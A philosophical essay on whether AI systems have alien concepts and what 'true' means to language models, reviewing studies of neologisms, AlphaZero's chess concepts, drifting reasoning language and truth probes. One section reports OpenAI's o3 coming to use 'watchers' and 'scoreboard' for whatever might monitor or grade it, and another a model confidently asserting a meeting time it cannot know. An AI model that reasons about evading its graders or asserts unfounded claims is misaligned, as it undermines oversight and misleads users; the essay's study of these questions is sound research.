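Eklund believes that alien languages are possible, mainly because he has found no good argument against them. That is a reason to keep an open mind, but it doesn't show how likely any actual machine is to have such a language. His more specific reason for considering AI comes from the philosopher Gabe Dupre, who thinks that people learn language partly through an inborn ability specific to language, while neural networks learn it by general methods. If so, a network's English sentences might have a different structure behind the same words. Eklund calls this speculative and says it may be most reasonable to think that the network's sentences mean just what ours do. He is more confident that we have no reason to expect human structure in a language that an AI system developed for itself.

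### Witchcraft and strange answers

Before concluding that a machine has alien concepts, we should consider other explanations of its strange behavior. Browning and Theunissen (2026), in *The Problem of Apparently Irrational AI*, compare the puzzle of impressive models that behave irrationally with one that social scientists have faced when studying other cultures. They recommend the pragmatic, pluralist approaches that social scientists developed, which allow more than one kind of explanation. They think these approaches also help us recognize when behavior really is irrational and is better explained without appealing to reasons.

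The Azande of central Africa believed that a man inherits witchcraft from his father, and that the men of a clan are all related through the male line. This seems to imply that if one man is a witch, all the men in his clan are. The anthropologist Edward Evans-Pritchard pointed this out, but the Azande didn't change their beliefs. According to Overing's *Introduction*, an essay on the debate that followed, Evans-Pritchard considered their beliefs about witchcraft logical but mistaken. Peter Winch replied in 1964 that our sense of what is real depends on the conventions of our society. This would mean that unrelated communities may have standards of rationality that nobody can measure against each other.

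*Zande Sorites* (2014) offers a more ordinary explanation by comparing Evans-Pritchard's argument to the ancient puzzle of the heap. Taking one grain from a heap of sand always seems to leave a heap, so it seems to follow that a single grain is a heap. Most of us accept each step but reject the conclusion. The Azande may have done the same with a chain of fathers and sons. If so, their response isn't evidence of a different logic, because we would respond in much the same way.

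Some strange answers from language models may have ordinary explanations. Models used to miscount the letters in "strawberry". They received the word as tokens, which don't show its spelling, and this explains the mistake better than irrationality or an unusual concept of a letter that would make their answers correct. An alien concept becomes a serious possibility when a model's odd uses of a word are consistent, carry over to new cases and help it succeed at something.

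### Learning from people and learning from games

Cappelen and Dever mention possible evidence of alien content in an existing model. Bills and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to describe what activated each of hundreds of thousands of units, or neurons, in the older model GPT-2 XL. One neuron seemed to respond to certainty, activating strongly on phrases like "beyond a shadow of a doubt", but it also responded to "police". GPT-4 described another as responding to truth, skin or sun. Only a small fraction of the descriptions captured much of what a neuron did. Bills and colleagues considered whether some neurons represented concepts that people have no words for.

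Cappelen and Dever say that these results don't straightforwardly show alien content. One reason for caution is that models seem to represent concepts as directions rather than single neurons, so we would expect some neurons to respond to a mix such as truth, skin and sun even if every concept in the model were familiar. Researchers looking for the wrong concept may also miss a familiar one, as happened with the Othello network, which sorted the discs by player rather than by color.

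Training on human text strongly favors acquiring human concepts, since they help a model predict what people write. The model may well have other concepts too, such as categories of text that are useful for prediction but that nobody has needed to name. These would mostly add to the concepts it shares with us, like the extra category in the lifespan example. Cappelen and Dever likewise conclude that ChatGPT's mind is "pretty similar" to ours, and treat alien content as a possible addition.

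Self-play removes this pressure. AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned chess from the rules and millions of games against itself, without seeing any human games or commentary. Its training favored grouping positions as chess books do only if that helped it win. It is therefore a much better place to look for concepts that people lack. But people designed the rules of chess, and anything AlphaZero represents about a position probably concerns pieces, moves and the chances of winning, which we can talk about. It also has no language whose structure could be alien.

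The most advanced language models now combine both kinds of learning. They start with human text, but much of their later training rewards results, regardless of the concepts used to reach them. If developers trained a group of agents together and rewarded them only for finishing a job, the agents might start using "cooperate" in their messages for a useful pattern of behavior that people had never identified. A linguist studying them would have advantages that Quine's linguist didn't. She could put the same agent in the same situation a thousand times, change one detail, and examine its activations as well as its answers. She would also know that the agents had first learned the word from human text, so she could look for the point in training at which they began to use it differently.

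## New words for machine concepts, and familiar words with unfamiliar effects

A linguist who found that a group of agents had given "cooperate" a new use could keep the word and risk forgetting the difference, or she could make up a new one. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) recommend neologisms, new words that either teach a machine a human concept or give people a name for one of the machine's. They think that people and machines divide the world differently, so that each have some concepts the other lacks. They also expect a closer look to reveal differences in concepts that both seem to share, such as whether a text is positive or negative.

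Hewitt and colleagues also hope that new words will keep researchers from seeing human concepts everywhere. In 2017, OpenAI found a single unit in a network whose activation roughly tracked whether a text was positive, and called it the "sentiment neuron". A made-up name would have reminded researchers that the unit might not track quite what we mean by "sentiment". But a made-up name can also mislead. If a doctor and a patient each had a private word for the patient's rash, they might not realize they were discussing the same thing. Hewitt and colleagues assume that human and machine concepts differ, but some apparent differences are really false beliefs or a lack of skill. In those cases, a correction or more practice would help more than a new word.

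### Whether scale or existing words would be enough

Hewitt and colleagues doubt that the gap between human and machine concepts will close by itself as models get larger. They say that although language models once struggled to write a coherent paragraph and now write good programs, a meaningless change to a prompt can still drastically change a model's answer, and nobody can explain why. They add that models which outperform people will probably widen the gap, since we don't yet know how to do what those models do.

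The point about prompts is weak, because a model might share our concepts but apply them unreliably. The point about superhuman models is better, though superhuman results don't always require new concepts. Mathematicians had failed for decades to find the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, yet Tao could explain it in existing mathematical terms.

Another objection is that we can describe any concept in the words we already have, if we use enough of them. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be possible but say that long descriptions make communication difficult. Without the word "house", we would have to describe a house every time we mentioned one, and we couldn't form "houseboat" or "courthouse".

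This reply is weaker than the title of their paper, because people can understand a clumsy description. Clumsy descriptions would still be a serious inconvenience. If mathematicians replaced "prime" with "whole number greater than 1 that is not the product of two smaller ones" throughout a long proof, few readers would finish it. But if a machine had alien content, someone would have to learn what a new word for it meant, which would be harder than inventing the word.

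### Teaching AlphaZero's chess to grandmasters

In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo astonished the Go champion Lee Sedol and the commentators with a move in a game it went on to win. People still discuss what idea was behind the move. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues set out to extract such ideas from the chess program AlphaZero and teach them to people.

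AlphaZero combines a network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations. Schut and colleagues collected positions where two versions of the program, one stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. For each position, they compared the continuation that AlphaZero chose with weaker ones that it had considered. They then looked for a direction *v* in the network's activations *z* that satisfied this condition at each step:

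v · z(chosen) ≥ v · z(rejected)

If *v* represented how active a player's pieces were, for example, the chosen plan had to keep them at least as active as the alternatives did. For plans that avoided something, such as losing a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality. Many directions could satisfy such a condition, so they preferred those that used few of the network's numbers.

The researchers then discarded most of the concepts they had found. To check whether a concept was teachable, they trained an earlier version of AlphaZero, which rarely chose the final version's move in positions illustrating the concept, on some of those positions and tested it on others. This step eliminated 97.6 percent of the concepts. They also tried to rebuild each remaining concept's direction from patterns of activation in top-level human games, and then from patterns in AlphaZero's own games. They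 dropped 27.1 percent of the remaining concepts because AlphaZero's games didn't consistently give the better match.

Four grandmasters who had all won world championship titles then tried positions that illustrated the remaining concepts. After studying AlphaZero's moves, all four got better at finding the moves it would choose. In one position, most players would continue attacking on the king's side by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead moved its queen to begin regrouping its pieces on the other side of the board.

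The study had only four players, so it is hard to tell how much they learned about particular concepts and how much they benefited from general practice with AlphaZero's style. Still, it suggests that people can learn at least some of what a superhuman program has discovered. Schut and colleagues introduced no new words, relying instead on the grandmasters' ability to generalize from examples. They say the concepts often combine familiar chess ideas in ways that go against traditional principles. A player who learns when to move the queen away from an attack may therefore be correcting a belief about chess rather than acquiring a concept that chess players lacked.

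### Adding one word to a language model

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested new words on a small language model, Gemma 3 4B. Suppose the new word is "zorb". The method works like this:

1. Freeze the model, so that training can't change any of its existing weights.
2. Add "zorb" to its list of tokens. Its vector starts as a copy of the vector for an unrelated word, such as "single".
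3. Write requests such as "How do I get promoted? Give me a zorb answer." Pair each one with an answer of the desired kind and one of the model's usual answers.
4. Adjust the vector for "zorb", and nothing else, to make the desired answers more likely.
5. Ask the model what "zorb" means.
6. Put the model's description in place of "zorb" in new requests, and see whether it has the same effect.

The model answers exactly as before when nobody uses the new word. As the distributional hypothesis suggests, "zorb" gets its meaning from the texts it appears with. But none of those texts describes what "zorb" means, so any correct description in step 5 goes beyond the examples.

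The researchers trained words for seven kinds of answer, using 700 questions for each, and tested them on 100 other questions. They measured how much of the gap between the model's usual answers and the training examples each word closed:

(result with the word − usual result) / (result in the examples − usual result)

Gemma's usual answers had 42.9 sentences on average, and the examples of one-sentence answers had 1.2. A word that brought the average down to 2.0 would therefore close 40.9/41.7, or 98 percent, of the gap. These are the percentages for all seven:

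| Kind of answer | New word | Model's description | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36 | 39 | 24 |
| Short | 105 | 110 | 58 |
| One sentence | 98 | 98 | 86 |
| Often uses "like" | 103 | 32 | 5 |
| Flattering | 103 | 100 | 33 |
| Refusal | 95 | 76 | 44 |
| Wrong | 103 | 127 | 24 |
| Average | 92 | 83 | 39 |

A figure above 100 means the effect was stronger than in the examples. One vector was usually enough to control the model's answers, and the model's own descriptions often worked nearly as well. Gemma described wrong answers as "like a digital shrug" when asked about the word for them.

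The 83 percent may overstate how well Gemma could describe the words. The researchers asked it twelve questions about each word, and a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, turned its replies into one description. Gemma's replies could also display the behavior they were supposed to describe. The researchers suspect, for instance, that Gemini detected Gemma's frequent use of "like" even when Gemma hadn't mentioned it.

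The synonyms did much worse, and many of them seem to come from the vector's starting point. For the word that made Gemma use "like" more often, the model gave "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". None of the four had much effect, and the word's vector had started as a copy of the one for "single". A model can evidently give a fluent explanation of a word that has little to do with the word's effect on its output, so the test in step 6 is essential.

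English already has names for all seven kinds of answer, so these results mainly show that people can teach a model a word for a human concept. In their earlier paper, Hewitt and colleagues tried to create a word for one of the model's own concepts. They had a Gemma model score its own answers, then trained a new word for "good" on the ones it scored highest. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely not" good in this sense, the model refused on safety grounds. It had never seen the new word with "not" in training, so the word combined with others as an ordinary adjective would. But the concept doesn't seem strange, since most people would also consider that refusal a bad answer.

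Another of Hewitt and colleagues' experiments came closer to naming a machine's concept. They trained a new word to refer to answers that a Gemini model assigns a higher probability than a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 67 percent of the time when the prompt contained the new word, compared with 28 percent when it contained five examples instead. People can use the word to ask for these answers, but they don't know what the answers have in common.

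### "Give me a lack answer"

Hewitt and colleagues trained Gemma to give one-sentence answers in response to a new word, then asked it for synonyms of that word. Its suggestions included "lack". When they asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length of its replies fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, which is 65 percent of the way to one sentence. Its recipe for tiramisu became "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The same request cut the median length of Gemini 2.5 Flash's replies from 37 sentences to 4, although nobody had trained Gemini on the new word. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, meaning a word that people see as unrelated to the original but that has the same effect on a model.

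This is weak evidence that Gemma means "brief" by "lack". People often whisper back when someone whispers a question, but the question doesn't mean "please whisper". If "lack" had a second meaning for Gemma, that meaning should carry over to other sentences. One could test this by asking Gemma whether "a lack visit" is a short one. Until somebody finds that kind of pattern, an odd causal effect is the simpler explanation.

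The synonym may not be "machine-only" either. "A lack answer" isn't normal English, so readers have to guess what it means. A person might decide that the answer should lack something, and write very little. Giving people the same request would settle this. Results for other words are also hard to explain by meaning alone. In the main experiment, asking for "a text answer" closed 60 percent of the gap, while asking for "a record answer" closed none of it, although neither word is obviously related to length.

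It is also unclear what the trained word meant. The examples were single sentences and also very terse, so the word could have picked up either property, much as "gavagai" could refer to a rabbit or its parts. Hewitt's post *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* reports that asking Gemma for a single-sentence answer doesn't produce the same terse tone as "lack" or the new word. This suggests the new word meant something closer to "terse". Researchers could test whether the word makes Gemma favor one long, rambling sentence or several clipped ones.

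### Odd words in written reasoning

Reasoning models also use ordinary words in unusual ways that nobody taught them, in the text they write before answering. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI, March 2026) reports that the words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" became more common in the reasoning of OpenAI's model o3 while it was being trained to do better at tasks. The words also increasingly referred to whatever might be monitoring or grading the model, rather than to anything in the task. The model used "Redwood", apparently from the organization Redwood Research, for almost anything related to AI safety or testing.

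Some of o3's reasoning is much harder to interpret. A commenter on *The unintelligibility is ours*, a post by 1a3orn, quotes the phrase "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". One possible explanation is that models are inventing a compressed language because developers often penalize long reasoning.

1a3orn tested this idea on a different model, DeepSeek V3.2, which had such a penalty in its training. While solving puzzles about events named after animals, the model dropped verbs and shortened "Dog" to "Dg", which takes two tokens instead of one. One passage took 92 tokens in this shorthand and 89 with the words written out in full. Another model's reasoning included a Chinese phrase with a wrong character that sounds the same as the right one. People make this mistake when they type Chinese by sound, which a language model doesn't do. 1a3orn concludes that models are imitating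 people's hurried notes.

That account of DeepSeek's shorthand is convincing, but it doesn't explain why o3's use of "watchers" changed during training. Drift is a better explanation for that change. A model's use of words shifts because nothing in training keeps it stable. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) studied training that rewards a model for results a program can check. They proved that this training allows the language of the model's reasoning to drift without limit, whereas training a model to imitate example texts does not. In their experiments, drift arose when models learned tasks that the base model couldn't already do. They also proved that developers can't restrict drift without restricting the reward a model can expect, though developers might accept some loss of reward in exchange for reasoning that people can read.

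Drift may not explain the repetition, though. In the comments on 1a3orn's post, a researcher who had studied o3 attributes the repetition of words like "disclaim" almost entirely to later safety training, but says other words had changed meaning before then. Another commenter has seen nothing as strange from other companies' models, including more capable ones, which suggests the details of OpenAI's training matter.

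The model seems to have changed what "watchers" refers to, because it used the word for similar things across different tasks. The change is modest, like calling a computer's pointing device a "mouse", and a reader can often work it out from context. "Disclaim disclaim" may mean nothing. Researchers could test both by editing the model's reasoning partway through and letting it continue. If replacing "watchers" with "graders" made no difference, the two words would probably be synonyms for the model. If deleting "disclaim" made no difference, it was probably filler.

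Readers are more likely to notice a strange string of words than a familiar word used in an unfamiliar way. OpenAI reports that "watchers" and similar terms were difficult to identify and took extensive manual review to find. If a model's use of "cooperate" shifted in the same way, its reasoning could still read like ordinary English, and a reader would have little reason to question the word.

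## What "true" means to a language model

A reader could just as easily miss a change in how a model used "true". To notice one, we need some idea of what a speaker must do to mean *true* by the word, and philosophers disagree about how much is required.

### The truth schema

"Snow is white" is true if snow is white, and not otherwise. Philosophers call the general pattern, which the logician Alfred Tarski made famous, the truth schema:

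"p" is true if and only if p

Almost any statement can take the place of p, though a few, such as "This sentence is false", lead to contradictions. Deflationists think there is hardly anything more to truth than this schema, and that anyone who accepts its instances has the concept of truth. In their view, we need the word "true" mainly to endorse statements without repeating them. If you say "Everything the witness told the court is true", you endorse each of her statements, including any you have forgotten.

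For a deflationist, a mind very unlike ours could have the concept of truth. A machine might detect copper by some sense we lack and have no interest in anything else. A deflationist can say that it means what we mean by "true" if it moves from "There is copper here" to "'There is copper here' is true" and back, and also reasons from "There is copper here" or acts on it. The second condition is needed because any text editor can add and delete words. So for a deflationist, whether a language model means what we mean by "true" depends largely on whether it means anything by its other sentences.

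### Facts, coherence and consensus

Other philosophers have looked for something that all true statements have in common. On the correspondence theory, true statements match the facts. On the coherence theory, they fit together in a consistent system of beliefs, though Bertrand Russell objected that a novel can be consistent without being true. On the consensus theory, truth depends on what a community of speakers accepts, or would accept, as correct.

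Arai and Tsugawa propose a consensus theory for chatbots. They argue that a model trained only on text has no senses, so it cannot check its sentences against the world. They think that when it writes "P is true", it only expresses its commitment to P, which is correct or incorrect by the standards of the people it talks to. When people compare a model's answers during training, a low rating works like the disapproval speakers show one another. Models can now rate each other's answers too, so the community that sets the standards might sometimes contain no people.

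This is a reasonable description of how a model learns which claims to make, but it conflicts with the truth schema. Suppose all the raters preferred answers saying that people use only 10 percent of their brains. If their agreement made the statement true, the schema would imply that people use only 10 percent of their brains, but ratings don't change how much of their brains people use. Consensus theorists often reply that they mean the agreement people would reach after unlimited inquiry. That is a better theory, but raters who spend a few minutes comparing two answers fall far short of unlimited inquiry.

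People who hold different theories of truth can still mean the same thing by "true". A correspondence theorist and a coherence theorist who disagree about whether the kettle is on will both go and look at it. They have different conceptions of truth, as two doctors may have different theories of the same disease. So if a model recited the consensus theory when asked to define "true", we would learn little about what it meant by the word. We would learn more from how it used "true" when the facts and the consensus differed.

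### A myth about the brain

In *Language Without Propositions* (2026), Mácha cites research which found that the myth about using 10 percent of our brains appears in text much more often than the correct claim. A model could therefore track at least three properties of a statement, which usually go together but can come apart:

| Statement | True | Widely believed | Often written |
|---|---|---|---|
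| People use only 10 percent of their brains. | No | Yes | Yes |
| People use virtually all of their brains. | Yes | Less widely | Less often |
| The cow jumped over the moon. | No | No | Yes |
| A piano weighs more than a teaspoon. | Yes | Yes | Hardly ever |

Pretraining directly rewards a model only for predicting what people write. But tracking the truth can help with this, because what happened in a football match or an experiment affects what people write about it. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) compares this with evolution, which favored people who had more surviving children but also produced people who track the truth, at least about some things. Later training adds other pressures. Human raters reward what they believe, while a program that checks a calculation rewards something closer to the truth. The training method therefore doesn't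 determine which of the three properties "true" stands for when a model uses the word.

We can test what a model means by "true" by asking about cases where the truth differs from what is widely believed. Suppose everyone in a village believes that the bridge is closed, and the local paper reports this every day, but the gate has been open since Monday. A model that uses "true" to mean *widely believed* should answer that "The bridge is closed" is true, while one that uses the word as we do should answer that it is false and that a driver could cross. Today's models easily answer such questions correctly, which is good evidence that they use the word as we do. They might still rely on something else when nobody draws attention to the difference, which is one reason to look inside them.

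### How a truth probe works

To build a truth probe, researchers record a model's activations as it reads statements that people have labeled true or false. They usually take the activations at the last token, since attention can bring information from the whole statement there. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use this linear classifier, where *h* is the list of activations for one statement and *μ* is the average over all the training statements:

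P(true) = σ(w · (h − μ)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training chooses *w*, the truth direction, so that true statements get high scores and false ones get low scores. A simpler method is to subtract one average from another:

w = average *h* for true statements − average *h* for false statements

Suppose a layer had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 2) for true statements and (1, 1) for the same number of false ones. Then *w* is (2, 1) and *μ* is (2, 1.5). Two new statements would get these scores:

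- activations (3, 1): 2 × 1 + 1 × (−0.5) = 1.5, and σ(1.5) ≈ 0.82
- activations (1, 2): 2 × (−1) + 1 × 0.5 = −1.5, and σ(−1.5) ≈ 0.18

The results may not be degrees of confidence, though they look like them. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2026) that a score of 0.5 might mean that the model is unsure, or only that the probe can't classify the statement.

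In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported that language models represent the truth of simple statements along a single direction in their activations. A probe trained on one set of statements also worked on others. They could change whether a model labeled a statement true by shifting its activations either way along that direction. Later tests showed that the result depended a good deal on the kind of statement and the layer.

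### Paris is not in Australia

Early probes were less accurate on negated statements. Herrmann and Levinstein describe testing another group's probes, which had been over 80 percent accurate on common facts. The original statements included "Penguins can fly" but no negations such as "Penguins cannot fly". When they added negated statements, accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 percent, even when the probes had some training on other negated statements.

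Poulis and colleagues found a likely reason by examining every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gets 1. By the fourth of the model's 32 layers, a probe trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" was almost perfect on new statements of the same kind. But on negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 scored about 0, because they ranked false statements like "Paris is not in France" above true ones like "Paris is not in Australia".

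A score of 0 is much more informative than 0.5, because the probes must have detected something, probably whether the city and the country belonged together. If they do, a plain statement is true but a negated one is false. Probes from the middle layers did well on both kinds of statement, so the activations there also reflected the effect of "not".

Probes also carry over to negated statements better in more capable models. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes succeeded on none of the topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B and all six in the version of that model trained to follow instructions. However, the researchers counted any score above 0.5 as a success and used only one layer of each model. In the 8B model, that layer was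 close to where Poulis and colleagues found the model still changing from one kind of representation to the other. Some of the failures may therefore be due to the choice of layer.

Bao and colleagues also tested probes on a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights. These scored between 0.50 and 0.58 on statements about animals, compared with 1.0 for probes on the trained model. The trained model's probes were therefore using what the model had learned in training, rather than learning to recognize true statements by themselves.

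### Sums, lists and background text

Some statements take work to check, such as this example from Poulis and colleagues: "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." For statements like this and for arithmetic, probes worked well only in later layers. That is unsurprising, since a model can't represent whether "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48" is true until it has done the sum. More seriously, probes were reliable mainly for facts the model could recall, and much less reliable when it had to calculate something and keep track of intermediate results. Telling the model to judge whether each statement was correct also changed the directions that the probes found.

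Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, studied how background text, such as a news fact-check or the plot of a film, affects a model's internal representation of truth. They told four models to support a statement in one prompt and refute it in another. They then subtracted the activations for the false reply from those for the true one, once with the background text and once without, and measured the angle between the two resulting directions. The angle was close to 90 degrees in early layers, so the directions had almost nothing in common. It dropped sharply by the middle layers but never reached zero. It was larger when the text contradicted what the model had learned in training than when the text agreed with it.

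These angles may have little to do with truth. Swapping the labels "true" and "false" for a statement would reverse both subtractions and leave the angle between them unchanged. The angles could therefore just as well describe how background text changes the difference between supporting a statement and refuting it. They still give researchers a reason to check that a probe built without background text also works with it.

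### A city called Staakess

Most truth probes have to label every statement either true or false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad gave 16 models statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", and classed these statements as neither. They adapted ordinary probes to output "neither" when the evidence didn't clearly favor one label. The probes still often labeled these statements true or false with confidence.

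Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad then trained three probes, one each for true statements, false statements and statements that were neither, and combined their results. This worked better, including on topics the probes hadn't seen. The "true" and "false" directions were not exact opposites. Their cosine similarity was greater than −1, and by one measure they spanned 1.93 dimensions, where a single line would span 1. Steering along the new "true" direction affected correct and random sentence endings differently, and this difference was almost three times as large as with the direction found by subtracting averages.

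These results are a good reason not to trust a probe that can give only two answers, but they don't show that models have a concept of truth with three values. "Staakess" is an unfamiliar name, and the third probe may detect unfamiliarity. People also believe some statements, disbelieve others and have no opinion about the rest, without thinking that the last group are neither true nor false. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but most of us assume it is either even or odd. Researchers could test a model on statements like that, which use only familiar words, to find out whether it treats ignorance as a kind of truth value.

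### Truth or wording

A probe can also succeed because true and false statements differ in their wording. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained simple classifiers on the letters and words of the statements Marks and Tegmark used, without using a language model. These classifiers did no better than guessing on most sets of statements, but they were 97 to 99 percent accurate on two sets that compared numbers. A probe trained and tested on one of those two sets could therefore do equally well without detecting truth.

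The results were much better for the probes when Garg trained on one subject and tested on another. After training on comparisons of numbers, the wording classifier was 49 percent accurate on translations from Spanish, while the published probes were 97 percent accurate. To see how much of the possible improvement over wording the probes achieved, Garg calculates:

(0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) ≈ 0.94

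Probes trained on plain and negated statements about cities were also 96 to 99 percent accurate on negated translations, while the wording classifier again did no better than chance. Probes that detected only which words belong together would have labeled the true negated translations false and the false ones true. So in these cases at least, the probes detected something closer to truth than wording or familiar pairs of words.

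The evidence is weaker for answers that models write themselves. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, had three small models answer trivia questions, then added the word "True" or "False" after each answer. They trained probes to detect whether the added word correctly described the answer. They used all four combinations of correct or wrong answer and "True" or "False" equally often, so a probe couldn't succeed just by relying on, for example, correct answers tending to be shorter. On two other sets of questions, the best kind of probe they tried for their method, a nonlinear one, scored between 0.57 and 0.74. Linear probes usually did worse.

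This test is attractive because it concerns the word "true" itself. But the more complicated kind of probe could still learn to treat "True" as appropriate after short answers and "False" after long ones. It could use an answer's probability in the same way, and Yu and colleagues had found that probes for correct answers often track probability. The probes also score too low to be reliable for catching a particular error.

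None of these tests clearly separates truth from common belief, since they use statements that almost everyone agrees on, such as where Paris is. Researchers could train a probe on uncontroversial statements and then test it on common misconceptions that the model labels false when asked. If the probe gave those misconceptions high scores, the direction it found would probably represent what people tend to believe.

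### Four tests for a belief

A probe might detect truth without detecting anything that we should call the model's belief. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for a belief-like representation, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy.** It is mostly right about statements where we would expect the model to know the answer. Otherwise the model's beliefs couldn't help to explain its success.
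- **Coherence.** It treats "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as opposites, works for combinations of statements and doesn't change when someone rewords a statement.
- **Uniformity.** The same way of reading it works for different subjects, so we can use it where we don't already know the answer.
- **Use.** The model relies on it in working out what to write.

Accuracy on simple facts is easy to achieve, but tracking many properties other than truth would also achieve it. Herrmann and Levinstein mention "true and easy to verify online" and "believed by most Westerners". Researchers need statements with settled answers to test accuracy, and those are the statements on which such properties match truth.

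Coherence can help here, because researchers can test it without knowing the answers. Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that it is enough, since popular opinion may be roughly coherent too. But popular opinion doesn't always follow the rule for "and". Suppose Ann believes that a tax is fair and useful, Ben believes only that it is fair, and Carol only that it is useful. Two of the three believe each statement, but only Ann believes both. A representation of majority opinion would therefore label "The tax is fair" and "The tax is useful" true, but label "The tax is fair and useful" false. Contested subjects like this would make a better test than cities. The results on negation suggest that the middle layers of more capable models are fairly coherent about simple facts.

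Current models seem to meet the uniformity criterion least well, because probes behave so differently on recalled facts and on calculations. Herrmann and Levinstein allow that a better method might find a pattern that simple probes miss, for instance by using later layers for more complicated statements. If no such method worked, a model might still track truth, but in several ways rather than through a single representation.

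There is some evidence that models use their internal representations of truth, but it covers a narrow range of tasks. Steering these representations can change whether a model calls a statement true or how it ends a sentence. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a more demanding test, in which a user is leaving the house in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers shifted the model's representation of "Umbrellas help keep people dry" toward falsehood and it then recommended the newspaper, the representation would be guiding its advice as a belief should. A deceptive model would also need accurate beliefs, so passing this test wouldn't show that a model was honest.

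Most of the models in these studies are small, and none is close to the most advanced models of 2026. The studies show that language models can have something like beliefs about simple facts, but not how far this extends to harder subjects or better models.

### Whether models have propositions

Mácha denies that current models represent truth at all. A proposition is what a statement says, such as that Paris is the capital of France, and it is what we call true or false. Mácha argues roughly as follows:

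1. To avoid making up facts, a model must be able to represent truth.
2. To represent truth, it must represent propositions, since these are what can be true.
3. Language models represent meaning at the level of tokens and have no separate representations of propositions.
4. So they have no concept of truth, and this is the main reason they make things up.

Mácha requires a proposition to be a separate unit that has a truth value, can be found and changed independently, and is linked to some checkable state of affairs. Models don't seem to store facts in such units. When researchers edited one model to stop it from saying that the capital of Namibia is Namibia, it also became less likely to give Moscow as the capital of Russia.

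That is good evidence against separate, editable units, but people may not have them either. A geography student who has just learned that Australia's capital is Canberra, not its largest city, may start to doubt that Paris is the capital of France. Nobody has found a place in her brain that stores only that fact. We still say that she believes propositions, because of how she reasons and acts.

The probe results also count against the third step. In the middle layers, activations at the end of a sentence reflect the combined effect of the city, the country and the word "not", which a representation of separate words couldn't capture. The model's representation may be too messy to meet Mácha's definition, but it depends on what the whole sentence says.

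Making things up doesn't show that a model has no concept of truth. Mácha's objection to theories of grounding is that a model could combine words that refer into a false statement, but people make false statements the same way. A model may also represent that a statement is false and write it anyway because another mechanism has more influence on its output. Mácha's argument is more convincing as an explanation of why it is hard to correct one false belief in a model without disturbing others.

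### Aiming at truth

Some philosophers think someone could sort statements correctly into true and false without fully understanding what "true" means. Michael Dummett compared truth with winning a game. Someone could learn which final positions in chess count as wins without learning that players try to win, and she would have missed the point of the game. Likewise, someone who could tell true statements from false ones but didn't know that people are supposed to assert the true ones would lack part of our concept of truth.

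Mácha thinks language models don't aim at truth, and compares them to Harry Frankfurt's bullshitters, who don't care whether what they say is true. But a bullshitter understands what truth is and could tell the truth if he wanted to. So a speaker can have the concept of truth without aiming at truth every time he speaks. At most, he has to understand that a false assertion is open to criticism. Models that withdraw a claim when someone refutes it, or explain what was wrong with a lie, show at least some of this understanding.

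Whether language models usually aim at truth is a separate question. In an example from *The Polite Liar* (2025), a model with no access to a calendar tells someone "The meeting is at 3 PM". Asserting something implies that the speaker is in a position to know it, and this model isn't. The paper attributes such behavior to training that rewards politeness to the user and ignores truth. This explanation is too simple for today's models, because developers also reward correct answers in subjects like mathematics, where a program can check them. A model may therefore aim at truth more reliably when it solves an equation than when it tells someone the time of a meeting.

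Poibeau, in *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs*, also argues that reference isn't enough, because a model may refer successfully and still produce false or unstable statements. Poibeau relies instead on Brandom's idea that asserting something means committing oneself to it. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) similarly argues that models only supply possible moves in the exchange of reasons, and people decide whether those moves are acceptable. When a model presents a tentative result as settled, readers may draw further conclusions from it, but the model never has to answer for the consequences, as *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) points out.

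Accountability makes a large difference to how far we should rely on someone's word, but it is less clear that it affects what she means by "true". A woman who writes "Every word of this is true" in an anonymous letter to a newspaper won't have to answer for it, but she means exactly what she would mean in court. An inferentialist could reply that she learned the word "true" from people who did hold her to account. Models have had something similar in training, where corrections change their weights, though as Leighton noted, they may not stand by a claim from one conversation to the next.

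### Which accounts count a model in

On a deflationary account, today's language models very probably share our concept of truth, as long as their other sentences mean what ours do. They can infer a statement from the claim that it is true, and the reverse, even in new stories. They can also separate truth from popular belief when a question requires it. Having the concept doesn't require a single truth direction inside the model, since people had it long before anyone could examine a brain.

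The correspondence theory also requires a model's statements to be about the world. If a model's words get their reference from the people who wrote its training text, then "Paris is in France" is true in the same circumstances whether a model or a person writes it. If its words refer to nothing, the model makes no statements that could match the facts, even if probes of its internal states give good results.

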